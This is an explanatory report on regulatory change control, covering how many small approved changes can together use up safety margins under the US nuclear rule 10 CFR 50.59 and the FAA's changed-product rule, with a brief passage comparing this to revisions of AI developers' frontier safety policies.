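# Cumulative small changes and the erosion of safety margins under change control

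## What change control is and how small changes can use up a safety margin

Change control is the procedure that sorts changes to an approved system into those that need a regulator's approval beforehand and those that the operator may make alone. Some version of it applies to nuclear power plants, aircraft, railways and medical devices. These systems often stay in service or production for decades, while their owners replace parts, rewrite procedures and look for more output or lower costs. Most of these changes are small, but together they can make a system very different from the one the regulator approved, even if each was acceptable when someone checked it.

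In 2003 an international committee of nuclear safety experts set up a working group on this problem. Its final report, the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Safety Margins Action Plan* (2007), traces it partly to economic pressure and the deregulation of electricity markets, which pushed plant owners to get more power out of existing reactors. Some owners did this with one large modification, which they analysed in depth. Others made several small design changes, which they did not test individually. The concern was that a plant could drift away from its original margins while meeting every regulatory requirement.

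### The approved baseline and the minor change

The approved baseline is the documented state of the system that the regulator last accepted as a whole. Nobody can test a reactor by putting it through its worst accidents, so the regulator approves a description of the plant and an analysis of how it would behave. In the United States, the safety analysis report contains both and covers a defined set of accidents that the plant must withstand. For an aircraft, the approval is a type certificate, which ties the design to the airworthiness standards it had to meet. For a medical device, the regulator looks at the version that the manufacturer described and tested.

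An approval covers only what its supporting documents describe, so a change raises the question of whether the approval still holds. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission revised its main change rule (10 CFR 50.59) in *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (1999). According to that notice, the operator evaluates a change to find out whether it might affect the basis on which the agency licensed the plant. This applies to changes in hardware, procedures and the calculation methods used in the safety analysis. The International Atomic Energy Agency's guide *SSG-71 Modifications to Nuclear Power Plants* extends the idea to the structure and resources of the organisation that runs the plant.

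A minor change falls below the threshold for prior approval or fuller assessment. Each regime sets and names that threshold differently. Under the IAEA guide, qualified staff make an initial safety assessment, an independent expert reviews it, and the result determines the change's category, based on its importance for safety. If the initial assessment clearly shows no adverse consequences, no further assessment may be needed.

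Operators are allowed to decide on some changes alone, partly to limit the workload of review. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission found that a strict reading of its older rule, which required review for any possible increase in the probability of an accident, had put a significant burden on the industry with no clear benefit to safety. The Commission also reasoned that because designers and regulators had chosen their limits and assumptions conservatively, a minimal variation should not disturb a licensing decision based on them. This argument is sound for one change, but it depends on there being margin to spare, and a change that uses some of that margin leaves less for the next one.

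### What a safety margin is

A safety margin is the distance between a system's expected performance and the point at which it is no longer acceptably safe. Engineers do not all measure this distance between the same two points. In *Safety margins of operating reactors*, the IAEA (2003) first defines the margin physically, as the difference or ratio between the value of a parameter at which a component fails and the parameter's actual value in the plant. Often nobody knows either value precisely, so in practice the margin is the difference between the regulator's acceptance criterion and a calculated result.

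A typical criterion for the metal cladding around nuclear fuel is a maximum temperature of 1,200 °C in an accident. If the calculated peak is 1,100 °C, the margin in this practical sense is 100 degrees. At a calculated 1,200 °C the margin is zero, but the fuel has not necessarily failed, because the regulator set the criterion below the point of real damage. Many nuclear engineers use "safety margin" only for the distance between the criterion and the onset of damage. An OECD working note calls safety margin "a fuzzy term", with some justification. The ambiguity matters for change control because a change can reduce either distance. A more powerful core raises the calculated temperature, while a more lenient criterion moves the limit closer to the point of damage.

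A plant has many safety margins. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, each barrier or system whose loss would be a safety problem has a separate margin for every mechanism that could destroy it. A change may use up much of one margin and leave most of the others unaffected.

The size of these margins was uncertain from the start. When engineers set the rules for today's older reactors in the 1970s, they knew too little about how a plant would behave in an accident, so they made pessimistic assumptions at almost every step. This left some distance between the plant and its limits, but the models were too crude to show how much. The basic purpose of a large research programme that ran into the 1990s was to find out. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency reports that by the time the tools were good enough, analysts were mostly using them to justify plant modifications and rarely to evaluate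 the margins.

Calculations can also show a safety margin that the plant doesn't have. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Electric Power Systems* (1988), a letter to all US reactor operators, describes a case at Crystal River Unit 3 in Florida. The emergency diesel generators there, which supply safety equipment when outside power fails, could carry 2,750 kilowatts continuously and up to 3,300 kilowatts for 30 minutes. In January 1980 another pump was added to the automatic load on one of them. A study put the new total above 3,000 kilowatts but still under 3,300. Like the original design study, it assumed a power factor of 0.8, which is the fraction of the connected electrical load that the generator has to supply as real power. The actual factor was 0.9. Correcting the factor alone raises a calculated load of 3,000 kilowatts to 3,375, and in November 1987 the operator reported that the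 load exceeded the 30-minute rating.

### Three possible reference points

People judge a change to be small by comparing the changed system with another version of it, called the reference point. The reference point can be the system as it stands today, as the regulator last approved it, or as it was originally.

Suppose a plant starts with 100 units of margin. Over the years it loses 20, and the regulator then reviews the whole plant and accepts it at 80. The operator makes two more changes that remove 4 units each, and now proposes another of the same size. With this proposal, the loss would be 4 units from the current state, 12 from the last approved state, and 32 from the original state. If the threshold is 10 units, the proposal would pass on the first comparison and fail on the other two.

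A moving baseline is a reference point that shifts to the current state after every change. A fixed baseline stays at an earlier approved or original version until a stated event, such as a new approval of the whole, resets it. The case for the moving baseline is accuracy. In 1999, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission explained why evaluations must take account of changes already made. It pointed out that some research reactors do not have to update their safety reports, but their operators must still judge a proposed change against the existing facility, not the facility as first licensed. This is hard to dispute as engineering, because an analyst who wants to know what a new pump will do needs to know what is connected to the generator now. But the current state alone cannot show how much the plant has changed since its approval.

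When the baseline moves after each change, changes that each pass the test can still add up to a very large loss. If each change may reduce the margin by up to 5 units, measured from where the previous change left it, twenty changes can use up a margin of 100 without breaking the rule. The test limits the size of each change but not the number of changes. An absolute limit on the end state would stop the decline, but only after all the margin above that limit was gone.

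Something similar has happened with aircraft designs and safety standards. In a rule published in the Federal Register (2000), the US Federal Aviation Administration said manufacturers were producing fewer completely new designs and more amended versions of old ones, some descended from models first certificated 25 years earlier. Small changes from one model to the next could add up to a considerable difference from the original. As a result, many of these products had never had to show that they met all the recent safety standards. The agency added that this did not make them unsafe, because in practice they had features that addressed the intent of most current standards.

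### How the losses build up

The simplest way for small changes to use up a margin is by adding up. At the Palisades plant in Michigan, the original study found that the load on the emergency diesel generators was within their continuous rating of 2,500 kilowatts. In 1982 a 450-horsepower pump was added to the automatic load on one of them. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, that pump and the other loads added since licensing meant the total was approaching the rating, though it was still acceptable under the agency's guidance. The total could be calculated because every change drew on the same quantity, measured in the same unit.

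Other effects multiply. Suppose an accident happens only if two independent barriers both fail, and each has a 1 in 100 probability of failing. The probability that both fail is 1 in 10,000. One change doubles the failure probability of one barrier, and a later change does the same to the other. Each change alone would double the risk, but together they quadruple it, to 1 in 2,500. A reviewer who adds the two increases, each measured against the original plant, will expect the risk to triple.

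Changes can also interact, so that the effect of one depends on whether another is present. At Palisades, the total load was below the generator's rating, but a computer simulation made in September 1987 with test data from that generator predicted that the voltage would collapse when the new pump, the last large load in the starting sequence, came on. An earlier simulation had found no problem, but it had used data from the other generator. It is not clear from this case how much of the trouble came from the pump and how much from the loads that were already there. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency notes that several changes can have a larger combined effect than the sum of their separate effects, and the IAEA guide on modifications accordingly has operators check each significant change for interactions with other design changes.

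The last way to use up a margin is to update the baseline after each change, so that the next change is compared with a baseline that already includes the earlier loss. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission described a version of this that begins without a physical change. An operator revises its safety analysis and updates the report. It later proposes a change to the plant that would have needed approval under the old analysis, but the result is still acceptable under the revised one, so approval seems unnecessary. To prevent this, the Commission required changes to the methods of analysis to be evaluated as well.

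Better calculation methods raise a related dispute. Suppose an old, pessimistic method gives a peak cladding temperature of 1,150 °C against the limit of 1,200 °C, and a more realistic method gives 1,000 °C for the same plant. The operator then raises the power until the new method also gives 1,150 °C. The reported margin is 50 degrees before and after, but the plant would now run hotter in an accident. The IAEA accepts that improved analysis can increase the margin and that operators may use some of the increase to improve performance. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency is more sceptical of claims that new methods "liberate" margin, and observes that the modified plant ends up closer to its limits than the old one was. Both descriptions can be right, because the new method increases the practical margin between the criterion and the calculated value, while the physical distance to failure shrinks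 only when the operator raises the power.

### The answers regulators have given

Regulators have dealt with the accumulation of small changes in three main ways. The US nuclear rule has operators judge each change on its own against fixed limits. The rules for aircraft, European railways and medical devices provide, in different forms, for assessing a proposed change together with earlier ones made since the last approval or update of standards. Other regimes cap the total risk or re-examine the whole system at intervals. The IAEA's *SSG 25 Periodic Safety Review for Nuclear Power Plants*, for example, recommends a review about every ten years, partly because the effects of modifications may have accumulated by then. A country can combine these approaches, as the IAEA's guides do by sorting individual changes by importance and also calling for periodic reviews of the whole system.

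Developers of advanced AI meet the same question when they revise a frontier safety framework, a published policy on how the developer will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. No regulator accepts the baseline for a voluntary policy. The developer writes and revises the text and decides which revisions to call minor. Anthropic (2026) lists eight versions of its policy from September 2023 to May 2026, and version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July. The company described several of the revisions as minor and version 3.0, of February 2026, as a comprehensive rewrite. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the first version included a commitment to pause development and deployment if the company could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next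 capability level. A reader who compares each version only with the previous one is using a moving baseline, while a reader who compares each with the September 2023 text is using a fixed one. The approved baseline of a voluntary policy is the version its issuer last accepted as a whole, which after a comprehensive rewrite is arguably the rewrite.

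## Judging each change on its own: the US nuclear rule 10 CFR 50.59

The rule 10 CFR 50.59 lets the operator of a US nuclear plant change the plant or its procedures without the regulator's approval, unless the change meets any of several criteria. The operator applies the criteria itself, to one change at a time. The Atomic Energy Commission, which regulated nuclear power before the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), issued the rule in 1962 and revised it in 1968. The criteria then stayed the same until the NRC rewrote them in 1999.

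The rule covers changes to the equipment, procedures and analyses that the safety analysis report describes. It does not cover the technical specifications, which are part of the licence and contain the limits that matter most immediately for safety. The operator always needs approval to change those. Quality assurance and emergency plans have their own rules for changes.

The criteria determine whether the regulator must review a change, not whether the change is safe. According to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Guidelines for 10 CFR 50.59 Evaluations* (2000), which the industry's trade association wrote for plant operators, the operator assesses safety through ordinary engineering work before applying the criteria. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission reported in 1998 that some operators had confused the two questions and concluded that a change they had found safe could not need approval.

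### The case for judging changes singly

The main argument for judging each change alone is that a fixed limit makes the plant's history irrelevant. If the dose from an accident may never exceed a certain value, the evaluator needs to know only the current dose and the dose after the proposed change, not how many changes came before. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stressed in 1999 that operators who make small changes without its prior approval must still meet every applicable regulatory limit and engineering code, so a long series of small changes is held to the same limit as one large change.

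The Commission also pointed out that it had estimated risk only roughly when it licensed the plants. Its reviewers sorted accidents into three broad classes: those likely to happen more than once in the life of the plant, those likely to happen once, and those unlikely to happen at all. For equipment, they generally assumed that a component failed and checked whether the plant could cope, without estimating how likely the failure was. Because they had not estimated that probability, a slight increase in it could hardly have changed their decision.

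There are practical reasons too. A cumulative test needs a common measure, but many evaluations under the rule are engineers' qualitative judgements. There is no obvious way to add up ten judgements that each found no clear increase in the chance of an accident. A low threshold for review can also harm safety. The Nuclear Energy Institute wrote that operators had withdrawn some beneficial changes after learning that they would require a burdensome licence amendment.

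The argument from fixed limits is the best of these, but it protects only the limit and allows changes to use up all the margin between the plant's present state and that limit. The argument from rough estimates gets weaker as changes accumulate, because thirty slight increases could together move an accident from one broad class to another.

### From "may be increased" to "more than a minimal increase"

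Under the old rule, an operator needed approval for a change if the probability or consequences of an accident or equipment malfunction "may be increased". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission conceded in 1998 that its staff's strict reading of these words required operators to prove that there could be no increase, even when they had no reason to expect one. The industry had published its own guidelines in 1989, which the regulator neither endorsed nor rejected. Under the version it submitted in 1997, only a discernible increase counted. The disagreement led to disputed inspection findings.

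The Commission saw a danger on both sides. If the threshold was too low, operators and regulators would waste effort on inconsequential changes. If it was too high, safety margins could erode without any review, and the Commission thought this especially likely when several changes combined. In the end it raised the threshold. Under the 1999 rule, an operator needs approval for a change that would:

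1. make an accident analysed in the safety report more than minimally more frequent;
2. make a malfunction of equipment important to safety more than minimally more likely;
3. more than minimally increase the radiation dose from an analysed accident;
4. more than minimally increase the radiation dose from an equipment malfunction;
5. create the possibility of a different type of accident from those in the report;
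6. create the possibility of a malfunction with a different result from those in the report;
7. exceed or alter a design limit for one of the barriers that hold in radioactive material;
8. depart from a calculation method that the report relies on, unless the new results are at least as cautious or essentially the same, or the regulator has approved the new method for that use.

Before applying these criteria, the operator screens out changes that cannot meet any of them. A change needs a full evaluation only if it affects a design function, the way staff or equipment perform or control that function, or an analysis showing that the function will work. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission gives the example of new bearings for a pump. The safety report may not mention the bearings, but it describes what the pump must do, so the operator has to check whether the new bearings affect that. The rule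 does not require written evaluations for changes that the operator screens out. If the operator screens out a change by mistake, there may be no evaluation of it to include in a later review of cumulative effects.

The Commission never found a general number for "minimal" in the first two criteria. It had told its staff that the word should mean more than "negligible". In February, William Travers, the agency's executive director for operations, reported in *Plans for Final Rule* (1999) that nobody could tell a minimal increase from a negligible one in a qualitative evaluation, and that the staff had found no meaningful figure that would suit all accidents and malfunctions. The commissioners asked for a clearer definition at a briefing in March. The staff then met the Nuclear Energy Institute, which, according to *Final Rule* (Travers, 1999), concluded that it could offer nothing more definite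 than its existing guidelines.

Some commenters wanted to use figures from Regulatory Guide 1.174, which deals with a plant's total risk. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission declined, partly because that guide was for changes that its own staff review. That left a test of whether an increase could be noticed, and in 2001 the Commission told its inspectors that the first criterion was meant to catch a "discernible, attributable increase" in the frequency of an accident. The accident must also stay in its original frequency class, but that alone does not show that an increase is minimal.

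This test works badly for a series of changes. Suppose each change makes an accident 10 percent more frequent, but the estimate is too uncertain for anyone to notice. After eight changes the accident is more than twice as frequent (1.1⁸ ≈ 2.14), and after 25 it is almost eleven times as frequent. Where two independent pumps must both fail, as with the two barriers in the previous section, eight changes of this size to each pump make losing the function about 4.6 times as likely. Each evaluator would have compared the plant with its state after the previous change and seen no clear increase, while someone who compared it with the original plant would have been much more likely to notice one.

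### How the reference point moves

All the comparisons in the rule refer to the safety report "as updated". Operators may go up to 24 months between updates, so the report can lag behind the plant. The 1999 rule closes this gap by treating the report as if it already included the revisions that follow from changes made since the last update. Each change therefore becomes part of the baseline against which the operator compares the next one.

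The 1999 notice gives an example. A plant's safety report states that a backup system will deliver 700 gallons of water a minute to the steam generators after an accident, but tests show that the pumps can deliver only 500. The operator repeats the safety analysis with the lower figure, using the same method, and finds that 500 gallons a minute is enough to stay within every limit. The operator may then leave the pumps as they are and change the figure in the report to 500 without the regulator's approval. This is reasonable because the plant can still perform its safety functions. But the report now describes a weaker system than the one the regulator reviewed, and whoever evaluates the next change will start from the lower figure.

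### The arithmetic of the dose rule

The Commission did define "minimal" numerically for radiation doses. Safety reports contain calculated doses for people near the plant after various accidents, and these can be compared with a regulatory limit. The limit for the thyroid gland was 300 rem (a unit of radiation dose) at the edge of the zone around the reactor.

In its 1998 proposal, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission considered three ways to define a minimal increase. The first was a fixed step of 0.5 rem. The second was a graduated scale that allowed steps of 10 percent of the limit for plants with calculated doses below half the limit, 5 percent for plants from there up to 80 percent, and 1 percent for plants above that. The third allowed an increase of 10 percent of the gap between the current calculated dose and the limit.

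These options have very different effects over a series of changes. With fixed steps of 0.5 rem, a plant with a calculated dose of 25 rem would reach the limit of 300 rem after 550 changes. On the graduated scale, the steps would be 30 rem at first, then 15, then 3, and the plant would reach the limit with its 27th change. Under the third option it would never reach the limit, because each step leaves nine tenths of the remaining distance. Most commenters preferred the third option, and the Commission adopted it. Travers records that one commenter supported the graduated scale because it would deal with cumulative effects. Under that scale, however, a series of permitted changes could have used up the entire distance to the limit.

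The calculation for the adopted rule is short. If the limit is L and the starting dose is D, the dose after n full-size steps is L − (L − D) × 0.9ⁿ. With a limit of 300 rem and a start of 25, there are 275 rem to use:

| Full-size changes | Calculated dose (rem) | Share of the 275 rem used |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 0% |
| 1 | 52.5 | 10% |
| 2 | 77.25 | 19% |
| 3 | 99.5 | 27% |
| 5 | 137.6 | 41% |
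| 7 | 168.5 | 52% |
| 10 | 204.1 | 65% |
| 22 | 272.9 | 90% |

After seven changes, the calculated dose is almost seven times its original value, and more than half of the original distance to the limit is gone. No single change broke the rule, and the dose is still well below the limit. If the Commission had measured every change from the original 25 rem, the operator would have needed approval for any dose above 52.5 rem.

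A second ceiling often stops the series much earlier. The Commission's Standard Review Plan, a handbook for its own reviewers, sets lower guideline doses for some accidents, and an operator may not exceed these without approval either. For a fuel handling accident, the guideline is 75 rem. The first full step takes the plant from 25 to 52.5 rem, but the second would take it to 77.25, so the operator has to stop at 75. For one version of a steam generator tube rupture, the guideline is 10 percent of the limit, or 30 rem, so a plant at 25 rem cannot take even one full step. These guidelines restrain accumulation much more than the 10 percent rule does, but only some accidents have them.

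Even with a guideline, whether an increase needs approval can depend on whether it is made in one change or several. In an example the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published with the 1999 rule, a single change raises the dose from a fuel-handling accident from 25 to 65 rem. The operator needs approval because the increase of 40 rem is larger than the permitted 27.5. But suppose one change raises the dose by the permitted 27.5 rem, to 52.5, and a separate change some years later raises it to 65. The second increase is 12.5 rem, below the 24.75 then permitted, so neither change needs approval under the dose criterion, even though the plant ends up in the same condition.

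The permitted increases become very small close to a limit. The limit for control room operators was 5 rem, so a plant with a calculated dose of 4 rem could add only 0.1 rem without approval. The Commission also considered differences of about 0.1 rem to be within the error of the calculation, so a plant already at 77 rem, above the guideline of 75, could go to 77.1 but not to 77.2. It is unclear from this example whether a plant whose report now listed 77.1 rem could use the same allowance again.

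The moving reference point can also put an operator at a disadvantage. Suppose there is no guideline and a plant has a calculated dose of 50 rem. The plant may make a change that raises the dose to 75 rem. If it first makes an improvement that lowers the dose to 25 rem, the next change may raise it only to 52.5 rem. Several commenters objected that a plant could lose flexibility by becoming safer. The final rule still measured the allowed increase from the current calculated dose. This protects improvements from immediate loss, but it also gives operators a reason not to record them.

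### The report on cumulative effects

In its 1998 proposal, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission said that it was "concerned about the cumulative effect of minimal increases" and wanted to make sure that several minimal changes did not together produce an unacceptable result. Because the new threshold would let some increases through without review, the Commission thought it would become more important to update the safety report accurately, screen changes carefully and consider earlier changes. It also wanted its staff to be able to track the cumulative effect.

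To do this, it proposed expanding the periodic update of the safety report. Operators would have to describe how all changes since the last update, taken together, affected the plant's safety analyses, including probabilities, doses, other calculated values and the performance of equipment. The proposal set no limit on the total effect and did not require approval when it became large. Because the count would start again with each update, a reader who wanted to know how much a plant had changed since it was licensed would have had to add up the successive reports.

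Most commenters on the reporting duty opposed it. The staff received nearly 60 letters on the whole proposal, including 35 from power reactor operators that generally endorsed the Nuclear Energy Institute's comments. According to Travers, many commenters said the duty would add to their burden, and one asked for a careful analysis of costs and benefits. Some said the dose rule was already self-limiting. Others argued that any effect important enough to appear in the safety report would lead to a revision of the report anyway, so the regulator would learn of it without a new duty.

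Under the industry's guidelines, a change passed only if it caused no discernible increase in probability, and engineers usually judged this without calculation. Operators also objected because they feared they would now have to put numbers on these judgements and do more evaluations to find the total increase.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's staff accepted the objections in February 1999. In October the Commission dropped the proposal, saying the burden was not justified given the specific criteria it had adopted and the existing duty to update the safety report. At least every 24 months, operators still had to submit a brief description of each evaluated change and a summary of its evaluation. They also had to include the effects of their changes in the updated safety report. A regulator could try to work out the total effect of the changes from these documents, but operators did not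 have to provide it.

The commenters' case was good for doses, because the safety report includes calculated doses and anyone with an old and a new edition can work out the change. The dose rule also slows the increase, but "self-limiting" overstates its effect, since a plant can still use half of the distance to the limit in seven steps. Their case was weaker for the frequency of accidents and the reliability of equipment. If ten evaluations each find no discernible increase, the updated report may contain no new figure, so comparing editions would not show any cumulative increase. The objection that operators would have to calculate these effects was probably right about the cost, but it also showed that nobody had the information the Commission wanted.

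The industry's best reply is that each increase was tiny. The staff had said that it would interpret "minimal" increases in probability as close to "negligible", and a few negligible increases do little harm. The strength of this reply depends on how many changes a plant makes, which the criteria do not limit.

### Barrier limits and calculation methods

The old rule had also required approval for any change that reduced a "margin of safety", without defining the phrase. The Commission received many suggestions for replacing this criterion. One commissioner, Nils Diaz, proposed deleting it, reasoning that a plant keeps the necessary margin as long as it complies with its technical specifications. Many commenters agreed. The Commission refused because technical specifications differed between plants and because the Commission was unsure how operators would apply the remaining criteria.

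Shirley Jackson, who chaired the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, put forward a stricter idea for discussion, which the Commission printed with its 1998 proposal. An operator could have made a change without approval only if the results of its accident analyses stayed at least as far from the limits as the results the regulator had relied on when it licensed the plant. The test would have applied to the net effect of several changes as well as to a single one. Because the baseline was fixed, small losses of margin in the results the test covered could not have built up without approval. No commenter supported a standard that allowed no worsening of the results.

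The Commission chose limits for the physical barriers instead. A power reactor has three: the metal cladding around the fuel, the boundary of the reactor's cooling system, and the containment building. The safety report gives limiting values for such quantities as the pressure each must withstand, and the operator needs approval for any change that would exceed one of these values, even minimally. Travers reports that the Nuclear Energy Institute, which had proposed a criterion of this kind, reasoned that the limits already had conservative margins built into them and that plants routinely operated at or near them, so a "minimal" change meant little there. The operator also needs approval to alter the limit itself, even to make it stricter.

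The criterion covers indirect effects, so an operator that changes a support system must trace the consequences through to the barriers. Unlike the dose rule, though, it does not slow the approach to the limit. Suppose the limit for pressure in the containment building is 50 units and the calculated peak after an accident is 40. The operator may use the 10 units in one change or in ten, and needs approval under this criterion only when the result would exceed 50. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stated that a change which neither exceeds nor alters such a limit does not reduce the margin of safety. The Commission therefore protected the distance between the limit and actual damage, and left the distance between the calculated value and the limit to the operator.

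The eighth criterion addresses the problem described in the previous section, in which an operator revises its analysis first and changes the plant later. In one of the Commission's examples, the safety report analyzes pipes in an earthquake using a damping value of 0.5 percent, which represents the energy the pipes lose as they shake. If the operator assumes 2 percent instead, the calculated stresses fall although the pipes are the same. The operator needs approval to change this assumption.

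The control has two gaps. An operator may alter part of a method without approval if the results are "essentially the same", which allows small shifts in the less cautious direction as long as they do not affect whether the plant meets a limit. It may also switch to another method that the regulator has already approved for the same type of plant and analysis, then use that method to evaluate later changes. The new method may show more room below the limit. The Commission accepted such switches because its staff had reviewed the method, but that review covers the method in general and does not consider how much margin a particular plant has already used.

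### Changes that offset one another

The Commission worried that operators would combine a harmful change with an unrelated improvement and report that the package needed no approval. In 1998 it said that an operator could treat two changes as one only if they were interdependent, meaning that the first caused the second. For example, a new pump seal might need more cooling water and therefore leave less for a heat exchanger.

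According to Travers, one commenter proposed letting operators evaluate together all the changes in a single project to restore, maintain or improve the plant. Another suggested grouping changes whenever their net effect was to reduce risk or increase it only minimally. The Commission agreed with many of the ideas and said its new controls on calculation methods had removed much of its concern, but it left the details to guidance.

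In March 2001, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued guidance for inspectors that kept the narrow approach. Operators were to review each change to the plant separately unless it was linked to other changes and could not be separated from them for functional reasons. They also had to meet each criterion on its own, so a lower dose from an accident could not offset a higher chance of that accident.

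Judging each change on its own is stricter here than a cumulative test that counts only the net effect. The regulator sees the harmful change even if the operator has made an improvement elsewhere. But when all the changes are harmful, judging them separately is more lenient, because each can pass without the others being counted.

The ban on combining changes also applies only within one evaluation. An operator may improve the cooling of the containment building this year, lowering the calculated peak pressure from 40 units to 35, and record the new result. In a later year it may make an unrelated change that raises the pressure back to 40 or even to 50. Neither change takes the pressure above the barrier limit, so the seventh criterion does not require approval for either. Under the barrier limits, improvements can therefore offset losses over time, even though the operator could not have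 combined the two in one evaluation.

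## Adding up earlier changes: aircraft design and European railways

A regulator can also judge a proposed change together with earlier ones. The main US rule for changed aircraft designs, 14 CFR 21.101, works this way, and so does an EU regulation on railway safety. Neither normally counts every change since the original design. For aircraft, the regulator counts changes made since the affected part of the design last had to meet newer safety standards.

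### The case for counting earlier changes

The best reason to count earlier changes is that test results become weaker evidence as a design moves further from the version tested. A manufacturer tests one version of an aircraft thoroughly, then argues that the next version is similar enough for most of the old results to apply. If each version only has to resemble the previous one, this argument looks equally good every time. Ten successive weight increases of 4 percent make an aircraft 48 percent heavier (1.04¹⁰ ≈ 1.48). A landing test at the original weight is poor evidence for the heavier aircraft, even though no single increase was large enough to make anyone doubt it.

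Adding up earlier changes also removes the advantage of splitting a change. In the nuclear example in the previous section, an operator needed approval to raise an accident dose from 25 to 65 rem in one change but not in two. If the second change had to be judged together with the first, the operator would need approval either way.

For aircraft, a further reason is that the limits themselves go out of date. Aviation authorities keep amending their standards to improve safety, and a manufacturer that never made a large change could go on building to standards several decades old. This problem, described in the first section, led the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to propose a new rule in 1997 and adopt it in 2000.

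Nuclear operators objected to a cumulative report partly because they would have had to put numbers on qualitative judgements. That objection is weaker for aircraft, because manufacturers know the weight, thrust and length of every model they have built.

### What a "significant" finding decides

Before the 2000 rule, the FAA could require newer standards only if a change was a new design or a substantially complete redesign of a component or system, and the standards in the original certificate were inadequate for it. Even then, the newer standards only had to provide the same level of safety as the old ones. An industry committee that advises the agency quoted the old text in the FAA's *Changed Product Rule (CPR) Aviation Rulemaking Committee (ARC) Addendum to Final Report* (2026).

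The 2000 rule reversed this. The latest standards now apply to a change and to the areas it affects unless the applicant qualifies for an exception. The FAA explains the procedure in an advisory circular known as AC 21.101-1B, the FAA's *Establishing the Certification Basis of Changed Aeronautical Products* (2016). It sorts changes into three classes:

| Class of change | Standards that apply |
|---|---|
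| Substantial | The manufacturer needs a new type certificate, and the whole aircraft must meet the latest standards |
| Significant | The changed and affected areas must meet the latest standards, with some exceptions |
| Not significant | The applicant may keep the existing standards if they are adequate |

Here the class of a change determines which standards it has to meet, whereas the nuclear criteria determine whether the regulator reviews a change at all. A manufacturer that avoids a "significant" finding can therefore save a great deal of redesign and testing.

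Even when a change is found to be significant, the applicant can still use an older standard if meeting the latest one would be impractical or would not add materially to safety. Aeroplanes of up to 6,000 pounds and non-turbine helicopters of up to 3,000 pounds can often keep the standards in their original certificates.

### How the FAA counts

The applicant first identifies the exact configuration it wants to change, which the FAA calls the baseline product. This can be a recent model with several approved modifications, so the baseline changes as the design develops. To keep earlier changes from being overlooked, the applicant must also consider "previous relevant design changes", whose effects accumulate, such as successive increases in thrust, weight or fuselage length. They count if they were made in the area the new proposal affects and the standards there were not upgraded as a result.

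Next, the applicant checks whether the change is substantial, either alone or as the latest in a series. A change is substantial if most of the existing evidence of compliance no longer applies. If the change is not substantial, the applicant may choose to meet the latest standards. In that case, the change needs no further classification, and later changes in the same area start from the newer standards.

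An applicant that wants to keep older standards sorts its changes into related groups. A group is automatically significant if it meets at least one of three criteria at the level of the whole aircraft:

1. The general configuration is not retained, for example because a conventional tail becomes a T-tail.
2. The principles of construction are not retained, for example because composites replace metal in the main structure.
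3. The assumptions used for certification no longer hold, for example because an unpressurised cabin becomes a pressurised one.

The applicant proposes a classification, and the FAA makes the final decision. In the remaining steps, they work out which areas the change affects, consider exceptions and check that the resulting set of standards is adequate. At this last step, the FAA can require a newer standard even for a change that is not significant, if the old one does not adequately cover the new design.

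The circular includes a worked example of the count. An applicant proposes to increase an aircraft's weight by 5 percent. Two earlier changes had already added 4 percent and 3 percent without any upgrade of the standards. The applicant must therefore treat the proposal as an increase of about 12 percent. (The FAA simply adds the figures. If each percentage applied to the weight at the time, the total would be 12.5 percent.)

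The same circular has a table for small aeroplanes in which an increase of less than 5 percent in maximum take-off weight is normally not significant, unless it invalidates the assumptions behind the design. Each of the two earlier increases was below 5 percent, but together they came to 7 percent. The new increase of 5 percent brings the total to 12 percent, more than twice the figure in the table.

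The 12 percent increase is not automatically significant. The FAA does not classify it in its example, and its table of significant changes for small aeroplanes gives no figure for weight. The applicant still has to find out whether the original assumptions hold, but now for an aircraft 12 percent heavier than the one last assessed against upgraded standards. The FAA also warns that cumulative effects may change the classifications in its tables, so an applicant making one of a series of changes cannot rely on the entry for a single change.

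### When the count restarts

The count restarts when the manufacturer upgrades the standards for the affected area, because the manufacturer must then show that the current design meets the newer standard. The evidence no longer depends on each version's similarity to the one before it, going back to an older model.

An upgrade may cover only one area, so the starting point for adding up changes can differ between parts of the same aircraft. The FAA circular illustrates this with three imaginary models, the X-100, X-200 and X-300, each derived from the one before. An applicant wants to change the X-300. Its standard for how well the structure tolerates damage is still the version that applied to the X-100, because the FAA granted an exception for the X-200. The applicant must therefore consider the relevant changes that led to both the X-200 and the X-300, even though the model name changed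 and other standards may have been upgraded, and assess whether the aircraft now needs to meet a later version of this standard.

A fixed baseline can also allow an upgrade to be undone. In another example, an airliner's original standards do not require seats that have passed dynamic crash tests, but the airline's operating rules do, so a company installs an interior with such seats. The airline later sells the aircraft to an operator with different rules, and the new operator replaces the interior again. The new interior is compared with the unmodified aircraft, so it does not have to meet the seat standard, which applied only to the interior that was removed. In this case, the fixed baseline preserves the older and weaker standard.

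### Planned sequences and unrelated changes

In addition to counting previous changes, the circular covers planned ones in paragraph 5.13. A manufacturer that plans to reach a new product through several changes should tell the FAA when it applies for the first one and describe their combined effect. The FAA then classifies the whole planned product. If the FAA finds out later that an application belongs to such a sequence, it re-evaluates the changes as a group.

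This rule is meant for a manufacturer that divides one project into small applications. It works only if the manufacturer discloses its plan or the FAA recognises the pattern. A manufacturer that adds a little weight every few years without a long-term plan has no sequence to disclose, so only the backward count applies.

Grouping changes limits which ones the FAA adds up. Changes are related if one depends on another or cannot exist without it. For instance, a manufacturer may lengthen the fuselage to carry more passengers, which makes the aircraft heavier, so it needs more thrust. The changes in length, weight and thrust form one group, along with a new cabin interior, because cabin length affects evacuation. A modernised flight deck introduced at the same time is normally a separate change, because the aircraft does not need it to carry more passengers.

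The FAA assesses each group of changes separately, so a manufacturer does not have to apply the latest standards to new cockpit displays just because it lengthened the fuselage in the same year. But this also means that ten unrelated changes can each be classed as not significant, however different the aircraft is at the end. The circular partly compensates by defining affected areas broadly, to include handling, evacuation and other characteristics of the whole aircraft. Two changes with different purposes may therefore still affect the same area. Otherwise, only the test for a substantial change considers the aircraft as a whole.

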